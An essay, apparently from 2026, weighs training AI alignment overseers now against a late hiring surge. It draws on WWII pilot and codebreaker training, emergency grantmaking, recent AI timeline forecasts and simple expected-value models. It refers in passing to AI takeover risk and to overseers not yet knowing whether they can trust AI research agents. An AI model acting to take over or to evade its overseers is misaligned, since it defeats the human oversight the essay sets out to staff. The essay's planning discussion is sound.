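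Japan lost most of its experienced pilots in the first year and a half of the war. It planned a much larger training programme after the defeats of 1942, but this took time to set up. By 1945 Japan was certifying pilots for combat after less than four months of training. When Japan surrendered, its pilots averaged just over 100 hours of flying, compared with 600 for American pilots. The Survey concluded that Japan's pilots were no match for the Americans.

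Short training was only part of the reason. The United States also had better aircraft overall after the early campaigns, and many more of them. Japan's fuel shortage hurt its operations as well as its training. At Hitoyoshi, a naval air base that opened in February 1944, more than 6,000 teenagers enlisted hoping to fly. According to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, most learned aircraft maintenance instead because there weren't enough planes or fuel. Recruits to alignment research could be in a similar position if security rules kept them away from the models they had come to study.

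The Survey also blames Japan for doing much less than the United States to protect and replace its trained pilots. A small group of experts can be very effective at first, but it gets weaker with every departure if nobody is preparing successors. AI companies lose experts to rivals and dismissals rather than combat, but they still have to replace the people they lose.

In 1944, when Japan's pilots could no longer do their job, commanders turned to suicide attacks, partly because flying into a ship took little skill. About 19% of these missions hit or damaged a target. A company without enough good judges might make a similar but far less drastic change by reducing a safety review to a checklist that newcomers could complete. It would then have plenty of reviewers, but they would no longer be answering the question that made the review necessary.

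### Fifty grants in six weeks

AI safety had a small surge in 2022, when Ajeya Cotra made her first 50 or so grants in roughly six weeks after FTX collapsed. If she worked a normal week, she had an average of less than five hours per grant.

FTX's foundation had already promised money to many of the applicants, so somebody had presumably assessed them once. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the projects she funded seemed like reasonable bets. But nobody had worked out in detail how, for example, research into models' internal workings would lead to a technique that helped prevent an AI takeover. She says most of her foundation's technical grants at the time depended on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. Overseers of AI agents that do research can't rely on this shortcut, because they don't yet know whether they can trust the agents.

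Cotra later tried the opposite approach. She wrote a detailed call for tests of AI agents, with examples of good and bad tests, and made $25 million of grants through it. She accepts that a critic could argue she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort. But in her experience, careful research changes the details of decisions in ways that can matter a lot. Several people worked on the programme part-time, but this didn't obviously speed it up, and Cotra thinks she might have got through the grants faster alone.

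She doesn't say how the 50 emergency grants turned out, so they show that someone who knows a field well can make decisions very quickly, but not whether those decisions were good. Speed was a sensible choice for her because a bad grant usually wastes only money and time. It would be harder to defend when deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model.

### How alignment oversight compares

An overseer's job includes tasks as different as translating messages and breaking new ciphers, so the table lists two of them separately. The entries are rough judgements.

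| Task | Narrow? | Do mistakes show quickly? | Experienced teachers? | Related skills? | Result of short training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Japanese messages | Yes | Often, but not missed nuances | A few | Yes | Good enough for the job |
| Flying, United States | Fairly | Usually | Yes, many | Mostly no | Good on the whole, with many dropouts |
| Flying, Japan from 1943 | Fairly | Usually | Fewer and fewer | Mostly no | Poor |
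| Emergency grantmaking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fast, but quality unknown |
| Auditing agents' experiments | Yes | Usually | Few | Yes, for scientists and engineers | Untested |
| Judging whether a model is safe | No | No | Very few | Partly | Untested |

Auditing is quite similar to the work Bedford trained people for. The main difficulty is the shortage of mentors in alignment organisations, but they might manage with few teachers by using Bedford's method. One good teacher took a class of 23 through the same material, and the best students then helped teach the next class. This is possible when everyone can work on the same text and the teacher knows what it says. Auditors could train this way on studies with known flaws.

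A surge looks much less promising for judging whether a model is safe. That work most resembles breaking new ciphers and making emergency grants, and the people who did those jobs under pressure already knew their fields. Tiltman had nearly twenty years' experience of ciphers when the war began, and Cotra had spent about six years at her foundation. These cases include no example of beginners succeeding at such work, though they don't prove that beginners would have failed.

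Emergency training also needs time for corrections. America had been fighting for almost two years before its army gave new pilots adequate instrument training, and the army could still benefit because the war lasted until 1945. If crunch time lasts 12 months, a company that took as long to fix its course would be too late. It would be safer to train one small class before crunch time begins, so that the company can find out what the course fails to teach and change it.

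## When does training now beat waiting?

An early class helps only if it finishes before the company needs it, and nobody knows when that will be. Toby Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers this kind of timing choice for work to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes.

He argues for waiting because we are bad at foreseeing what work will be needed. Somebody who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong kind, or that other people would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

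Ord also gives reasons to do some things early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course soon. An hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Skills are more useful the longer someone has to use them, which is why most people get a degree at the start of their career. And some work can't begin until earlier work is finished, which Ord calls serial depth. He is less certain of this reason than of anything else in the essay, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

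He therefore recommends early education only if the improvement lasts and takes little effort to maintain. Good judgement about experiments may meet that condition, but knowledge of this year's tools doesn't. The argument for training overseers early also relies on the steps having to happen in order, because people have to run experiments before they can judge them well, and judge them well before they can train others.

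When Ord wrote the essay, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. He suggested spending the next decade mostly on building up people and resources, then shifting toward specific research in the decades after that. By that schedule, the decade for building up ended in 2024.

Leong (2022) gave a more detailed warning in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, using the example of someone starting a local AI safety group. In the example, it takes two years to develop good programmes, two to expand them and five to run them. The members then need five years to become capable researchers and do five years of research, for a total of nineteen years. One reader replied that if AI timelines were short, it was already too late to recruit undergraduates. Another had the impression that many leading researchers did useful work almost immediately, or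 within about a year. A funder today can skip the first four years of Leong's example, because programmes like MATS already exist.

### How much time is left

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He argues that people should plan for the whole range instead of picking a year. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives sooner, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He lists training promising students among the projects that take years to have an effect.

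Many forecasts are much shorter. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" an even chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expected AI that covers the whole range of human thinking to follow three to six years later. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AI with human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

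The best recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

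In 2025, Ajeya Cotra guessed that expert-level AI would arrive in the early 2030s. After reading METR's report, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If she is right about the threshold, crunch time may already have begun.

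The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has also changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

AI timeline forecasts are hard to plan around because they can change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

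Forecasters' recent errors about AI have mostly been underestimates of its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts underestimated progress and that superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, did even worse. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on employment and GDP by now.

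Short forecasts therefore deserve more weight than they did in March. Ord's threshold is also later than the one that matters for training, because a company needs its overseers before AI is powerful enough to take over. But his advice to plan for a range of dates still seems right, partly because the new forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, and some people are trying hard to slow it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks most non-technical people in the field should spend the next 6 to 12 months pushing for a pause or a much slower pace. If they succeed, many people who begin training now will have time to finish.

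### Whether to concentrate on the short forecasts

A funder who thinks a late crunch time is more likely might still plan for an early one, because few people would be ready for an early one, so each would matter more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made an argument like this in reply to *Broad Timelines*. He added that plans for the near future are easier to get right, and that work aimed at an early crunch time usually remains useful if crunch time comes late. At the time, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

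Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each is. Effort does more in the 2027 world because less of the necessary work will have been done. But preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, and Forethought estimates that this future would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. The main reason is that a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, focusing on the 2027 world makes sense only if people could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50% more there.

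Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately might meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because a short period leaves little time to start projects and train people, and spending tens of billions of dollars well would be hard. Forethought suggests that funders aim for dates closer to 2035. The estimates are very rough, and Forethought says its ranking might have been different on another day.

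For overseers, these two pieces of advice conflict. A funder preparing for 2035 would pay for training, but trainees need mentors, and the mentors are the experienced researchers who should be working as if crunch time were a year away. Money can't resolve this conflict, because mentoring and research require the same people's time.

### A simple model

A rough calculation helps to show which assumptions matter. Early training produces an overseer if crunch time comes after the person's lead time and the person is still in the field when it arrives. The expected value of training one person now is

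P(crunch time comes after the lead time) × share of trainees still in the field.

A surge produces someone useful if the warning and the hiring both come in time, but that person will be less good than a seasoned overseer. Its expected value is

P(warning and hiring come in time) × quality relative to a seasoned overseer.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that crunch time comes late enough for early training to pay off, which is Ord's figure for a five-year project, and that 70% of trainees are still in the field by then. Early training is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of a seasoned overseer per person. If a surge has a 60% chance of starting in time and its recruits are 40% as good as seasoned overseers, it is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per person, less than half as much.

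The surge can still be worth more per dollar. If a surge recruit costs half as much to train and savings grow by half before the surge, the money that trains one person now would train 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 recruits later. Those recruits would be worth 3 × 0.24 = 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the person trained now. Even if crunch time were certain to come late enough, training that person now would be worth only 0.7.

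The choice therefore depends on whether the field has a greater shortage of people or money, and its leaders mostly think the greater shortage is of people. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that much of the coming funding depended on AI companies going public, and Anthropic has since done so.

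That favours the per-person comparison, but thousands of people want to be trained, so a surge could hire three recruits for every early trainee if it had enough mentors.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. One unit of money is the cost of training one person now, so the figure for early training is the same per person as per unit.

| Assumption changed | Early training | Surge, per person | Surge, per unit of today's money |
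|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Only a 20% chance that crunch time comes late enough | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Only half of trainees stay in the field | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Surge recruits are 70% as good as seasoned overseers | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| Surge recruits are 20% as good | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Surge recruits cost as much as early trainees | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Savings grow tenfold | 0.56 | 0.24 | 4.80 |

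The value of early training depends most on the date. A new graduate who starts in January 2027 would probably be ready between 2029 and 2031, so if the November forecasts are right, a reasonable guess is that they have a 20% chance of finishing in time. In that case, early training does worse per person than a surge.

But the calculation counts trainees who run out of time as worthless, and someone interrupted after a year of training should be at least as good as a surge recruit. If such trainees are worth 0.4, early training is worth 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.36. A surge might also do better than 0.24 if crunch time is that close, because METR's report already serves as the warning. With a 90% chance of starting in time, a surge would also be worth 0.36. The two figures match because I chose convenient numbers, but they should be close anyway, because if crunch time is a year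 away, someone who begins training now is already part of the surge.

If crunch time comes late, more of the people trained now will have left by then. If a tenth leave each year, 73% remain after three years but only 28% after twelve, which is about when Ord's median falls. A funder who knew crunch time would come in 2038 would do better to start training people around 2035, and would need to train well under half as many. Because nobody knows the date, some people have to train earlier than will turn out to be ideal.

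The surge's 60% chance of starting in time is a guess, and recent events support both higher and lower figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. In a 12-month crunch time, the same delay would leave the public uninformed for almost a third of the period.

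Recruiting can be quick, however. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes preparing a two-week programme for people who want to found safety organisations. In the first two days, five people signed up, but three of the sign-ups were spam. By the fifth day, the organisers had 30 participants and were turning good people away. Recruiting and vetting were still the hardest part, and it is too early to know how well the organisers chose participants.

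The quality figure may also mislead, because three recruits who are each 40% as good as a seasoned overseer don't necessarily add up to more than one. Their contributions do nearly add up if the job is auditing records. But suppose a seasoned overseer has a 50% chance of noticing that a whole set of papers depends on a doubtful assumption, and a surge recruit has a 20% chance. Three recruits who think independently have a 49% chance between them, about the same as the overseer, so the surge loses its advantage per dollar. If the same AI tutor has taught all three to overlook the same things, their chance could be as low as 20%, which would put the surge at a large disadvantage per dollar.

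The growth of savings is uncertain too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major safety funders have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. Suppose a funder's savings have a 10% chance of falling by 80% and otherwise grow by half. The surge is then worth about 0.66 per unit of today's money instead of 0.72. If the chance of a crash is 25%, the surge and early training are worth the same. A crash might also mean that AI progress had slowed, in which case the funder would have less money but more time to train people.

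### When the surge needs mentors

Training people early makes a larger surge possible later, because they become its mentors and each senior researcher can supervise only so many newcomers. The calculation so far has ignored this limit and assumed that a funder could buy a surge of any size.

Suppose the field has 20 mentors who can each take three people, now or during the surge, and a funder can afford to train 60 people now. For each place left unfilled now, the funder can use the money saved to train three recruits during the surge. Early trainees who finish in time and stay can also mentor three recruits each. Recruits without a mentor contribute nothing, and the other numbers are the same as in the first case.

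| People trained now | Recruits the savings could pay for | Recruits with a mentor if trainees finish in time | Recruits with a mentor if they don't | Expected value, in seasoned overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 60 | 60 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 120 | 102 | 60 | 33.7 |
| 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 37.0 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 36.8 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.6 |

The best plans train some people now and save some money for a late surge. A funder who saves everything can afford 180 recruits but has mentors for only 60, so two-thirds of the money goes unused. Training 30 people now raises the expected value from 14.4 to 37.0, partly because those people are overseers themselves and partly because they make a larger surge possible.

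Spending everything on early training loses about a tenth of the best plan's value, while saving everything for later loses about three-fifths. The forum post *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that, for AI safety donations in general, giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. It also predicts that getting new people ready in time will become increasingly hard.

Better AI tutors would strengthen the case for saving. If each mentor could take six people, saving everything would be worth 28.8, and the best plan would be to train only 10 to 20 people now, which would be worth about 40. With no limit on mentoring, saving everything would be best.

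Training some people now can still beat saving everything, even if the forecast is very short. With only a 20% chance that trainees finish in time, saving everything is worth 14.4, while training 40 people and saving the rest is worth 20. The surge can use only a third of the money, so spending the rest on training takes nothing away from it. But the funder might have a better use for that money, such as buying AI labour. The 20 mentors would also spend part of what could be their last ordinary year teaching people who may never finish. If their own research is urgent, losing that time could easily outweigh the gains from training.

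### What the model leaves out

Some trainees go on to make AI more powerful. In the model, they count only as a loss to the field, but they could also do harm. In the career data that a MATS commenter cited, eight people worked on alignment for every one who worked on capabilities. At that ratio, if 70% of trainees stay, about 9% join capabilities work. If each of them cancels the contribution of one overseer, the value of early training falls from 0.56 to 0.47 per person, still well above the surge's 0.24. Each would have to cancel the contributions of almost four overseers to make the two options equal. Some of them would have joined an AI company without any safety training, so the harm caused by training is probably smaller than this estimate.

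Skills can also go out of date. *Broad Timelines* points out that the core technology of AI could be quite different by 2035, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote the paper. If early trainees lost a quarter of their value by crunch time, early training would be worth 0.42. If they lost half, it would be worth 0.28, hardly more than a surge recruit. People who stay in research keep learning, so this would mostly affect those who take a course, return to another career and wait to be called. This reserve would need regular refreshers, and the courses should spend more time on judging evidence than on tools.

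The largest omission is probably the research trainees do before crunch time. Suppose a year of ordinary alignment research is worth a twentieth of what a seasoned overseer contributes during crunch time. With 70% of trainees staying, a little under five years of such research would raise early training from 0.56 to 0.72, enough to match the surge per dollar. Ord also expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which makes a year of research worth more now than in the 2030s. But a longer wait also gives savings more time to grow, and if crunch time comes in 2027, trainees will have done almost no research by then.

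The first trainees would also help funders decide what to do next. Nobody knows whether surge recruits would be 20% or 70% as good as experienced overseers, and the value of a surge ranges accordingly from 0.36 to 1.26 per unit of today's money. Training a small class in early 2027 could narrow the estimate of recruit quality within months. This is what Ord calls course setting, which he thinks is worth more the earlier it happens.
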